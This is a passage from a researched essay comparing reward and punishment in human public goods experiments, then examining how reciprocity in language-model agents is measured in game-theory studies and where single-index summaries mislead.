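To find out which sanction mattered, Gürerk then ran communities that had only one. The punishment-only community did as well as the one with both. In the reward-only community, cooperation began fairly high and then declined. In another experiment, team leaders chose whether to motivate their teammates with rewards or punishments. Nearly all began with rewards, but most eventually switched to punishment, and contributions broke down completely in teams that relied on rewards.

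The difference in price between rewards and punishments may explain part of this. In the community with both tools, one token spent on punishment took three from the target, while one token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. Offsetting the cost of contributing therefore took three times as many tokens with rewards as with punishments. Rand and colleagues set the same price for both and found them equally effective.

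Gürerk also reports that people raised their contributions by about 0.44 tokens for each punishment token they received in the previous round, but didn't raise them after a reward. The lack of response to rewards is weaker evidence than it looks, because people mostly reward those who already contribute a lot, and someone who gives all 20 tokens can't give more.

### Effects on earnings

Higher contributions don't always lead to higher earnings. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, every group that could only reward earned more than every group that could only punish, even though both kinds of group contributed about the same amount.

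The design made a large difference in earnings likely. If everyone contributes fully, each player earns 32 tokens a round. If everyone also rewards everyone else, each pays another 12 and receives 36, for a total of 56. Punishment can't raise anybody's total above 32. When the researchers measured earnings as a share of the maximum possible under each set of rules, they found no significant difference between reward and punishment. They argue that ways to help others while giving up little are common in everyday life, which is a good reason to care about the extra 24 tokens. But those tokens come from the opportunities to help, not from rewards being better at getting people to contribute.

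Punishment often lowers a group's earnings before it raises them. In the first round of Gürerk's experiment, people in the community with sanctions contributed more than people in the community without them (12.7 tokens against 7.3) but earned less (38.1 against 44.4), because they spent so much on punishing. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other community. By the end, people rarely needed to punish, and over the last ten rounds high contributors who punished earned only about 1 per cent less than those who did not.

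Whether punishment has a net benefit depends heavily on the setting. The largest experiment on the question, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), recruited 7,100 people and compared games that allowed punishment with otherwise identical games that didn't. It varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk.

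The experiment had two waves. The first covered many settings, and the second repeated a smaller number of new ones several times. On the scale used for earnings, 0 means nobody contributes, and 1 means everybody contributes everything and nobody rewards or punishes.

| | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment | Earnings without punishment | Earnings with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
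| **First wave** | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| **Second wave** | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

(The fall in earnings in the second wave just misses conventional significance.)

If nobody had spent anything on rewards or punishments, contributions of 80 per cent would have produced earnings of about 0.80. Actual earnings were 0.63, so sanctions used up roughly a fifth of what the group gained by cooperating. Players already contributed nearly three quarters of their money without punishment, which left little room for improvement. Punishment might have helped more among less cooperative people.

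Results varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. Whether players could communicate mattered most, and punishment worked better when they could. It also worked better when they could reward one another, which fits Andreoni and colleagues' finding that reward and punishment are complementary. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile, but only if players could communicate.

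The damage a player could do per coin spent barely predicted whether punishment would be profitable. Balliet and colleagues had also found that this ratio didn't affect how much punishment raised contributions.

Alsobay and colleagues then asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict earnings in the new settings. Even when averaged, neither group's predictions were noticeably better than giving the same average answer every time. A statistical model based on the first wave explained about half the variation. The experts presumably knew that communication and game length matter, but not how such features combine.

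### Counter-punishment and feuds

Punishment costs much more when the target retaliates. Suppose Ana contributes 20 tokens to a four-player public goods game and Ben contributes nothing. As in Rand and colleagues' experiment, a player can pay 4 tokens to take 12 from someone. Ana pays 4 tokens to punish Ben, then loses another 12 when he retaliates. Each time they repeat this exchange, both lose 16 more.

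| | Ana's total loss | Ben's total loss | Loss to the group | Rounds needed to recover the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana punishes Ben** | 4 | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| **Ben retaliates** | 16 | 16 | 32 | 3 |
| **Ana punishes Ben again** | 20 | 28 | 48 | 4 |
| **Ben retaliates again** | 32 | 32 | 64 | 6 |

(The last column assumes that Ben then contributes 20 tokens in every round, which makes the group as a whole 12 tokens richer each time.)

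If Ben gives in after the first punishment, Ana soon profits, because every round in which he contributes brings her 8 tokens. If he retaliates twice before giving in, she needs four rounds to recover her losses. If he never gives in, they each lose 16 tokens in every exchange without any benefit to the group.

The same readiness to respond in kind has the opposite result when the first move is friendly. If Ana pays 4 tokens to give Ben 12 and he does the same for her, both are 8 tokens better off and have a reason to do it again. Ana and Ben could have the same dispositions in both examples, so in groups whose members strongly reciprocate both friendly and hostile acts, the outcome may depend a lot on who does what first.

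As Rand and colleagues point out, most experiments on punishment make feuds difficult by hiding who punished whom or by regrouping people every round. These experiments probably make punishment look more effective than it is among neighbours or colleagues, who can usually work out who punished them. Nikos Nikiforakis tested this in 2008 by letting people punish those who had punished them. Balliet and colleagues report that punishment raised contributions by 1.03 and 1.63 standard deviations in two versions of his experiment, but by only 0.21 and 0.51 in the other two, which appear to be the ones that allowed retaliation.

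Free riders who don't know who punished them may guess that it was the high contributors and take revenge on all of them. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that people in many places punish those who contribute generously. Some of this is probably revenge for earlier punishment and some of it spite.

The threat of punishment can't get people to contribute if they expect others to punish them for contributing. Rand and colleagues note that punishing people for contributing is rare in the United States and Britain but common in Greece and Oman. Balliet and colleagues estimate that in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, punishment raised contributions by 1.36 standard deviations in the American sample and 1.38 in the British one, but made no clear difference in the Greek (−0.16) and Omani (−0.01) samples.

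### Four Colombian communities

The players in these experiments were mostly strangers. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, however, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities who already knew one another. Each participant saw photographs of the adults in the community and played three games for real money. In the first, they could keep a set of coins or place them on other people's photographs. In the second, every photograph started with a coin on it, and they could take as many as they liked. In the third, they could spend coins to reduce other people's earnings by four times as much.

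The table shows the correlation between how one person treated another and how that other person treated them. The figures are adjusted because some people give, take or punish more than others, and some are targeted more than others.

| | Giving | Taking | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coastal** | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| **Lowland** | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| **Highland** | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.01 |
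| **Altiplano** | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

In the altiplano community, the average participant gave money to about 8 per cent of the others, but to 31 per cent of those who had given to them. The average participant punished 1.5 per cent of the others, but 12 per cent of those who had punished them. Giving was clearly more mutual than taking in every community except the highland one. The estimates for punishment are too imprecise to rank against those for giving and taking, and the highland estimate for punishment is almost uninformative because only 45 people played there and they punished very little.

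Participants never learned who had given to them, taken from them or punished them, so they couldn't have been responding to moves in the games. The correlations must come from existing relationships. Friends gave to each other and people on bad terms punished each other, but the games can't show who started a quarrel. Mutual taking may not involve a quarrel. Participants often said they took from people who were well off, and two prosperous neighbours could easily take from each other for that reason.

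Redhead and colleagues also found that the relationship between punishing and generosity differed between communities. In the lowland community, people who punished more also gave more and took less. In the coastal and altiplano communities, punishers tended to take a lot and weren't generous. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that punishers on the coast may be poorer people trying to make the rich a little less rich, while lowland punishers may be enforcing a norm against taking. A study that pooled the communities could have found little connection between generosity and punishment, although there was one in each of these three.

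### Armed conflict and cultures of honour

If feuds grow out of negative reciprocity, places with more vengeful people might have more violence. A small comparison of the Colombian communities illustrates how hard this is to check, because the result depends on how punishment is measured. Guerrilla and paramilitary violence has affected the coastal and lowland communities, and many residents had to flee their original homes. Participants there punished an average of 2.1 and 3.1 people each, compared with 1.4 in the highland community and 1.6 in the altiplano. But the highland community is much smaller, so its members had fewer people to punish. As a share of everyone they could have punished, they punished the most (3.1 per cent, compared with between 1.1 and 2.0 per cent elsewhere).

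Falk and colleagues compared countries using their Global Preference Survey and found that armed conflict is more frequent where people report more negative reciprocity. This fits the idea that vengefulness prolongs wars. But the correlation could also arise without vengefulness causing any fighting, either because people who have lived through a war have more to avenge or because they have learned not to rely on the courts.

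Comparisons between countries are also less precise than the survey's size suggests, because its more than 80,000 respondents provide only 76 national data points. A correlation of 0.30 between two national averages would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.49, and the true uncertainty is larger because neighbouring countries share much of their history. The negative reciprocity score also relies on self-descriptions, which barely predicted punishment among students in Nairobi. If it is more acceptable in some countries to admit wanting revenge, national averages will partly reflect that difference.

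Even if countries with more vengeful people reliably had more conflict, this wouldn't show that the vengeful individuals do the fighting. Vengefulness varies more within countries than between them, and a government can start a war for reasons unrelated to how its citizens feel about insults.

Researchers who study herding try to avoid the problem of reverse causation by starting with how people's ancestors made a living. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that herders develop a culture of honour, in which a man must answer insults and thefts with violence to protect his reputation. Like the shepherd in the discussion of Frank's theory, a herder gains more than a farmer from a reputation for retaliating, because a thief can drive off a herd in one night but can't steal a field.

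The economist Yiming Cao and colleagues found that, worldwide, groups whose ancestors relied more on herding have more frequent and more severe conflicts today. In the Global Preference Survey, descendants of herders also say they are more willing to take revenge and punish unfairness.

Today's wars can't have caused people's ancestors to keep cattle, so this is better evidence than a simple correlation between vengefulness and war. But herding is most common on dry land that is hard to farm and govern. People there may fight over water, or settle disputes themselves because the police are far away, whatever their ancestors taught them about honour. Comparing the descendants of herders and farmers who now live in the same city would remove many of these differences, although people who move to cities may not be typical of either group.

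## What a single reciprocity score hides

Researchers would have had trouble linking vengefulness to herding or war using a survey that gave each country one reciprocity score, because the score would have mixed vengefulness with gratitude. Researchers who study AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or negotiating on someone's behalf, often report a single score. Many of these agents run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. A language model can read the rules of a game and reply with a move, so researchers can test it in much the same experiments as a person.

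In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 games, recording 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Before each move, a model read the rules, the number of rounds (usually ten) and everything that had happened so far. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so that words like "cooperate" couldn't influence the choice.

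Let p be how often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and q how often it cooperates after its partner defected. Affonso's reciprocity index is p − q. An agent that ignores its partner scores 0. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, scores 100 percentage points.

| | After cooperation (p) | After defection (q) | Index (p − q) |
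|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic)** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash (Google)** | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| **GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI)** | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| **LLaMA 3.3 70B (Meta)** | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

The index separates Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which both respond strongly to their partners, from GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defects, and from LLaMA, which cooperates more after a defection. But it gives Claude and Gemini nearly identical scores, which hides a difference between them. Affonso also reports p and q, and uses them to call Claude a "strict reciprocator" and Gemini a "grudge-holder".

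### The same score with opposite outcomes

Suppose one agent always repays cooperation and forgives half of all defections, so its p is 1 and its q is 0.5. Another repays cooperation half the time and never forgives, so its p is 0.5 and its q is 0. Both have an index of 0.5.

If the forgiving agent plays against a copy of itself, the two eventually forgive each other's defections, and once both are cooperating, neither ever stops. Two copies of the unforgiving agent end up defecting for ever. Even if both start by cooperating, their cooperation rate falls to 50 per cent in the second round, 25 per cent in the third and 0.2 per cent in the tenth.

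To find the long-run result for any p and q, let s be the share of rounds in which each copy cooperates. A share s of an agent's moves then follow cooperation by its partner, and the rest follow defection, so

s = p × s + q × (1 − s), which gives s = q ÷ (1 − p + q)

The result is 100 per cent for the forgiving agent and 0 for the unforgiving one. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) describes this kind of strategy using both s and the index, which together determine p and q. The index alone is not enough to determine both.

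The value of s depends on how often an agent forgives (q) compared with how often it fails to repay cooperation (1 − p). Claude Opus 4.6 forgives 4.5 per cent of the time and fails to repay 7.2 per cent of the time, so s is 4.5 ÷ 11.7, or about 38 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash forgives 0.3 per cent of the time and fails to repay 16.4 per cent of the time, so s is about 2 per cent. Despite its negative index, LLaMA would cooperate with its copy about 21 per cent of the time, far more than Gemini 3 Flash.

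These figures are calculated rather than observed, because Affonso tested Claude Opus 4.6 only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, never against a copy of itself. The estimate is also imprecise because it depends heavily on a small q. The model cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections, so the true rate could easily be from 2 to 9 per cent. That range alone would put s between roughly 24 and 54 per cent.

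The formula also describes only the long run. Each round, the gap between the current cooperation rate and s shrinks to p − q times its previous size, so an agent with a high index takes a long time to leave its opening behaviour behind. If both copies opened by cooperating, two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 would still cooperate 59 per cent of the time in round ten, and two copies of Gemini 3 Flash 21 per cent. Over all ten rounds they would average 76 and 51 per cent. (For tit-for-tat the gap never shrinks, and the formula gives zero divided by zero, because the opening moves determine everything that follows.)

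Finally, the formula assumes that an agent responds only to its partner's last move, with the same probabilities in every round. If that assumption is wrong, p and q themselves are hard to interpret.

### Long punishments and fixed habits

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move, from memory-one strategies, which can also depend on the player's own last move. Tit-for-tat is reactive, but grim trigger is not, because it cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

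Suppose a partner defects in round three and cooperates in the other nine rounds. Tit-for-tat defects once in return and otherwise cooperates, so its p is 100 per cent, its q is 0 and its index is 100. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but defects from round four onwards. It cooperates after only two of the partner's eight relevant acts of cooperation, so its p is 25 per cent and its index is 25. Grim trigger scores much lower even though it punishes much more severely, because the index counts most of its punishment as a failure to repay kindness.

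Affonso describes Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour as consistent with grim trigger. If that's right, some of its failures to repay cooperation may be prolonged responses to earlier defections.

An agent can also get a high index without responding to its partner at all. Suppose it tosses a coin before the first round, then makes the same move in all ten rounds. If it plays tit-for-tat twice and the coin gives each result once, it cooperates in nine of the ten rounds that follow cooperation by its partner and in none of the eight that follow defection. Its index is 90, higher than that of any model Affonso tested. The agent seems responsive only because tit-for-tat copies its previous move. The opponents Affonso used in the prisoner's dilemma included tit-for-tat and several other strategies that respond to the model's own moves, so a habit of repeating the same move may have raised some of the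 models' scores.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separated habit from reciprocity. They ran 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between pairs of agents using the same model. They then estimated how much a model's chance of cooperating depended on its own last move (habit) and on its partner's last move (reciprocity), holding the other move constant in each case.

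| | Effect of partner's last cooperation | Effect of own last cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | +24.3 points | +28.8 points |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | +14.1 points | +27.7 points |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | +16.9 points | +57.3 points |
| **Grok 4.20** | +18.9 points | +69.0 points |
| **Qwen3 235B** | −9.5 points | +74.9 points |

All five models depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, though the difference was small for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of this probably comes from the instructions. Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish", and an agent that follows such an instruction in every round will look like a creature of habit. (Qwen, which had the largest habit effect, also reacted most to these instructions. Oddly, it cooperated far more when they told it to be selfish.)

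Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both studies, with an index of 63.4 in Affonso's data and a partner effect of 24.3 in Han and colleagues' data. The studies differ in their prompts, payoffs and opponents, so habit may explain only some of the gap. But readers who took one figure as the model's level of reciprocity would get a very different impression depending on which one they saw.

### The missing neutral partner

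Even perfect measurements of p and q wouldn't show whether an agent rewards or punishes. For that, a researcher needs a baseline, b, which is how often the agent cooperates with a partner who has been neither kind nor unkind. The index then splits into two parts:

p − q = (p − b) + (b − q)

The first part is how much kindness raises cooperation, and the second is how much unkindness lowers it. Two agents can have the same p, the same q and nothing else in common:

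| | Neutral partner (b) | After cooperation (p) | After defection (q) | Response to kindness (p − b) | Response to unkindness (b − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grateful agent** | 40% | 90% | 40% | 50 | 0 |
| **Resentful agent** | 90% | 90% | 40% | 0 | 50 |

The first is rather like Ruth. The second treats a kind partner no better than a stranger and reacts only to bad treatment.

The closest thing to a neutral partner in Affonso's data is the partner in round one, who hasn't done anything yet. Affonso reports opening cooperation rates for nine models, seven of which appear here.

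| | Opening rate (b) | Response to kindness (p − b) | Response to unkindness (b − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | −7.2 | 95.5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100% | −11.3 | 91.2 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 89.7% | −17.5 | 88.2 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 86.9% | −9.4 | 84.1 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.5% | +0.3 | 62.1 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 12.8% | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.4% | −0.3 | 1.4 |

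A model that always opens by cooperating can't become more cooperative after a kindness, so its index can reflect only its response to unkindness. It might still reward kindness in a game that left room for it. This limits the literal reading of the results, which is that none of these models rewards cooperation, and neither do the other two, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did have room, so its result is more interesting, but fragile. The model never cooperated in round ten. If its partners cooperated about as often in round nine as in earlier rounds, leaving out round ten would raise its p from 62.8 to about 71 per cent and its response to kindness from almost nothing to about 8 points. The opening move isn't a pure baseline either, because with nine rounds still to come, a model may cooperate to encourage its partner, regardless of how it would treat a neutral partner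 it would never meet again.

Other ways of reporting results leave out different information. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) scores niceness, forgivingness and retaliation separately. Niceness is the rate of opening by cooperating, which gives b, and forgivingness is the rate of cooperating straight after the partner defects, which gives q. Retaliation is defecting straight after the partner defects, so as a share of the partner's defections it equals one minus forgivingness. None of the three scores measures how often a player repays cooperation.

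*CoopEval* (2026) charts how often each model chose each action after each action by its partner, in games that include the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. This shows p and q separately, and in games with more than two options it can also show how strongly a model responds. But a chart of responses to the previous round can only start at round two, so it doesn't show how a model treats a neutral partner.

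### Withdrawing cooperation is not always punishment

Even a purely selfish player defects against a defector in a plain prisoner's dilemma, so a low q may mean only that the agent protects itself. But the agent may also make the same moves because it is trying to teach its partner to cooperate, or because it would give up some of its own payoff to hurt a defector if it could.

A high p is just as ambiguous, because cooperating with a cooperator also keeps a profitable relationship going. The last round removes this motive. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54.1 per cent in round nine to zero in round ten, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, so much of their earlier cooperation was probably what Sobel calls instrumental reciprocity. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 55.6 to 56.9 per cent, even though it had nothing left to gain. But Affonso doesn't split the last-round figures by what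 the partner had just done, so the cooperation that remained could reflect repayment or plain generosity.

Some of the ten games make the index even harder to interpret. In one, players decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than 60 per cent of them go. A player who stays home because the bar was crowded last time isn't retaliating against anyone.

Giving agents a separate tool for punishment avoids most of these problems. An agent that pays to reduce its partner's earnings after the last round can't be protecting itself. A separate tool also shows whom an agent punishes. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that some models tended to punish high contributors, a pattern p and q could not have shown.

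### Averages, ratios and categories

Researchers who measure rewarding and punishing separately can still lose the difference if they summarise their results with an average, which is the most natural summary. Suppose both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are uncorrelated, as they nearly are in the German survey. Their average then correlates at about 0.71 (1 divided by the square root of 2) with each score.

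Although a correlation of 0.71 seems high, it means the average explains only half of the variation in either gratitude or vengefulness. Among people with the same average, the standard deviation of gratitude is still 0.71, compared with 1 in the whole population. Anyone in this group who is more grateful than another member must be less vengeful by the same amount.

| | Positive reciprocity | Negative reciprocity | Average |
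|---|---|---|---|
| **Grateful pacifist** | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| **Ungrateful avenger** | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| **Typical person** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging can also hide associations. In Dohmen and colleagues' German data, the positive and negative reciprocity scores were linked to life satisfaction almost equally but in opposite directions. If the two scores are uncorrelated, a person one standard deviation higher on the average of the two would be less than 0.01 points more satisfied. A researcher who had only the average would conclude that reciprocity is unrelated to life satisfaction.

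Another possible summary is the ratio of punishing to rewarding. It shows which of the two an agent does more often, but not how often it does either. An agent that punishes on 1 per cent of occasions and rewards on 2 per cent hardly reciprocates at all, yet it has the same ratio as one that punishes on 40 per cent and rewards on 80 per cent. The ratio is also unstable when rewards are rare, and undefined when an agent never rewards anyone. Comparing two agents' ratios can also mislead if one has met more cheats, because that agent will have had more reasons to punish.

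A third approach assigns each agent to a category. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about the general principles behind several kinds of preference, then gave them specific situations and made them choose between two options. For reciprocity, they list the possible principles as positive reciprocal, negative reciprocal or neutral. These categories exclude an agent that both rewards and punishes, which is what the theory of strong reciprocity predicts. The forced choice has a similar drawback. If a model chooses thanking a friend over confronting an enemy, we learn which it would do first, but it might well do both.

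The same experiment is also a warning against relying on what models say about themselves. Gu and colleagues compared how often a model endorsed a principle in general with how often it followed that principle in specific situations. For reciprocity, the two rates differed by an average of 62 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 29 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These averages come from only four general questions and 23 situations. (They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually declined to pick a side on the general questions.)

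### When one number is enough

The index does show very well whether you gain by being kind to a particular agent. LaPorte and Nowak analyse a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses a fixed number of points and the other player gains a fixed number. Suppose you give up 1 point to give an agent 3, and the agent can do the same for you. Cooperating now raises the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round from q to p, which is worth 3 × (p − q) points to you. You therefore gain by cooperating if the index, p − q, is above one third.

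By this calculation, each point you spend on Claude Opus 4.6 would bring back about 2.6 points, and each point you spend on Gemini 3 Flash about 2.5. GPT-5.3, whose index is 32.2, would return just under 1 point, so you would lose slightly. GPT-5 Nano would return almost nothing. If you only want to decide whether to cooperate with these agents, it doesn't matter whether they reward kindness or merely withdraw cooperation after unkindness, because the incentive is the same.

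The threshold also matters for whole populations. In the models of gradual evolution that LaPorte and Nowak describe, agents evolve to repay more cooperation and forgive more defections when the index is above the ratio of cost to benefit. They evolve to do less of both when the index is below that ratio. So a researcher who wants to know which populations can sustain cooperation has good reason to look at the index first.

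All of this assumes that agents respond only to the last move and that there is always another round. It also leaves out most of what an agent's owner would want to know. A company that lets an agent negotiate with suppliers needs to know whether the agent will return a favour that no contract requires, and whether it will spend the company's money to hurt a supplier who has let it down. An agent could do either without the other.

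### A test with two scores

A better test would copy the main features of the experiments on people. The agent starts with 20 tokens and meets each partner only once. A kind partner gives it 5 tokens and an unkind partner takes 5 away. A neutral partner has no decision to make. In half of the kind and unkind encounters the partner chooses what to do, and in the other half a random device chooses and the agent knows it.

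The agent can then spend up to 5 tokens on the partner. Each token adds 3 to the partner's earnings or takes 3 away, as the agent chooses, or it can spend nothing. The encounter then ends, and the rules say so clearly, so the agent has no reason to protect itself, to teach the partner a lesson or to invest in a relationship. The agent's scores are

positive score = rewards after deliberate kindness − rewards to a neutral partner

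negative score = punishment after deliberate unkindness − punishment of a neutral partner

Here are some invented results for one agent, in average tokens spent:

| | Spent on rewarding | Spent on punishing |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral partner** | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **Kind by chance** | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| **Kind on purpose** | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| **Unkind by chance** | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Unkind on purpose** | 0.2 | 1.7 |

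This agent has a positive score of 2.0 and a negative score of 1.5. Chance events account for 0.5 of the positive score, perhaps because the agent has more tokens to spare after a gift, and for 0.4 of the negative score. The rest of each score is a response to the partner's intentions. The agent also spends 0.8 fewer tokens rewarding deliberately unkind partners than neutral ones. An index based on cooperation would count this as retaliation, but here it stays separate from the tokens the agent spends on harm. The distinction matters because much of what looked like negative reciprocity among the students Bruhin and colleagues studied in Zurich was just reduced generosity.

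Comparing deliberate and chance events also has practical value. Baek and colleagues point out that if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the result can be a long and damaging vendetta. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) argues that a cooperative agent can safely forgive only if it can tell an honest mistake from exploitation. In that experiment, one type of agent returned to cooperation after 9 per cent of mutual defections when it couldn't communicate, and after 22 per cent when it could exchange messages with its partner. Two agents with the same negative reciprocity score may therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are, because an agent that punishes accidents as harshly as deliberate harm is far more likely to start a feud.

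Testers should also vary how they describe the game. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Across these versions, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37 and 45 per cent. The language of the instructions also affected cooperation. If an agent's positive score can change from 2.0 to 0.5 when the payoffs are in cents instead of tokens, neither score describes a disposition.

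Agents are easier to test than people in one respect. A researcher can run the same encounter hundreds of times without the agent remembering earlier attempts, so the random noise that weakens correlations in human experiments can become very small. Averaging over many descriptions of the game would reduce some of the remaining variation.

More repetitions can't make up for a shortage of models, though. To find out whether the models that reward also punish, researchers would have to correlate the two scores across models. With 25 independent models and a true correlation of zero, the observed correlation would fall between about −0.40 and 0.40 in 95 per cent of studies. Models from one developer often behave alike, as the four larger Claude models did in Affonso's data, so 25 models provide less information than 25 unrelated people would.

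## Whether language models reward more readily than they punish

The most direct way to test whether an agent rewards more readily than it punishes is to give it both options. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with seven language models in a public goods game. Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people in a similar game had punished more than they rewarded. But in other experiments, models have punished more often than people do.

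The game was based on the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people could choose a community with sanctions. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group with or without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens to keep or spend. As in the human experiment, each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient.

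| | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 15 tokens or more | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 93% | 86% | near 0% | 1.66 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 99.6% | 92% | 0% | 0.06 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 98% | 77% | 0% | 0.05 |
| **GPT-4o** | 98% | 53% | 0% | 0.00 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 59% | 83% | 0% | 0.50 |
| **o1-mini** | 28% | 24% | 69% | 0.60 |
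| **o1-preview** | 48% | 44% | 51% | 0.08 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 43% | 0% | 7% | 0.22 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 100% | 11% | 0% | 0.71 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 70% | 66% | 30% | 0.88 |

(The first three figures for people come from the final rounds, and the last from the whole game. The model versions date from July 2024 to January 2025. The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.)

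The models mostly chose to reward, although a token spent on punishment took away three times as much as a token spent on reward gave. But rewarding may have involved little sacrifice. If all seven agents send one token to each of the others, each pays six tokens and gets six back. One Llama agent planned to reward everyone equally this way. An o1-preview agent earned 66 tokens in a round, more than the 52 that full cooperation pays, after the others sent it 19 reward tokens. It gave higher future earnings as a reason to keep rewarding, so its rewards were instrumental reciprocity at best.

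Some of the reluctance to punish may also reflect caution about retaliation rather than forgiveness. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their decisions. Among the four models that don't reason before deciding, 31 per cent of the explanations for rewarding or punishing mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment.

### Whether there was anyone to punish

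A low ratio of punishments to rewards may mean only that few agents behaved badly. Agents would be equally ready to reward and punish if they spent one token to reward each agent that contributed at least 15 tokens and one token to punish each agent that contributed less. Given how much the Llama agents contributed, this rule would produce 0.08 punishments per reward. The actual figure was 0.06, so Llama's low ratio is not evidence that it was reluctant to punish.

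The same rule predicts a ratio of 0.31 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.89 for GPT-4o, but their actual ratios were 0.05 and 0.00. These two models do seem to have preferred rewarding, unless their agents considered a contribution of, say, 10 tokens acceptable. In one group running on o3-mini at medium effort, every agent contributed 10 tokens round after round, and one explained that it punished nobody because nobody had departed from the norm. GPT-4o mini had a higher ratio than predicted (0.50 against 0.20), though this comparison is rougher because its agents often chose the group without sanctions.

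Some models produced free riders, but mostly where nobody could punish them. Agents running on o3-mini at high effort chose the group without sanctions 29.5 per cent of the time and contributed 5 tokens or fewer equally often. The two rates were also close for o1-preview (52 and 51 per cent) and o1-mini (72 and 69 per cent). One o1-mini agent contributed 10 tokens in the first round, lost heavily to punishment, then moved to the other group and contributed nothing.

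People had more low contributions to punish than models did, at least at the start, because over half of the people who first chose the community with sanctions contributed fewer than 15 tokens. A fair comparison would need the rate of punishment per low contribution for both people and models, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't report.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) seems to show the opposite, but it has a similar problem, because its agents could punish but not reward. It tested twelve models, all released by 2025 and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game. In the median model, agents paid to punish in 97 per cent of games.

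This figure could be high even if agents punished rarely, because each game gave them 120 opportunities to punish (four agents, three targets and ten rounds). If a single purchase is enough to count a game, a model that punished at only 3 per cent of its opportunities would punish at least once in 97 per cent of games. The amount spent is more informative. The median was 2.5 points per agent per round, and each point spent took three from the target, so the average agent in such a group lost 10 points a round to punishing and being punished. That is half of what it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

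Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, probably because they had no reason to. In games without punishment, Qwen3-14B groups contributed half their points in both the first and last rounds, and Qwen3-8B groups contributed everything, with no measurable variation between games. The option to punish didn't change what either contributed.

### Victims and bystanders

Giving every agent the same provocation avoids the problem of missing free riders. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) showed an observer how one player had split 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), DeepSeek-V3 (2024), DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and o3-mini (2025).

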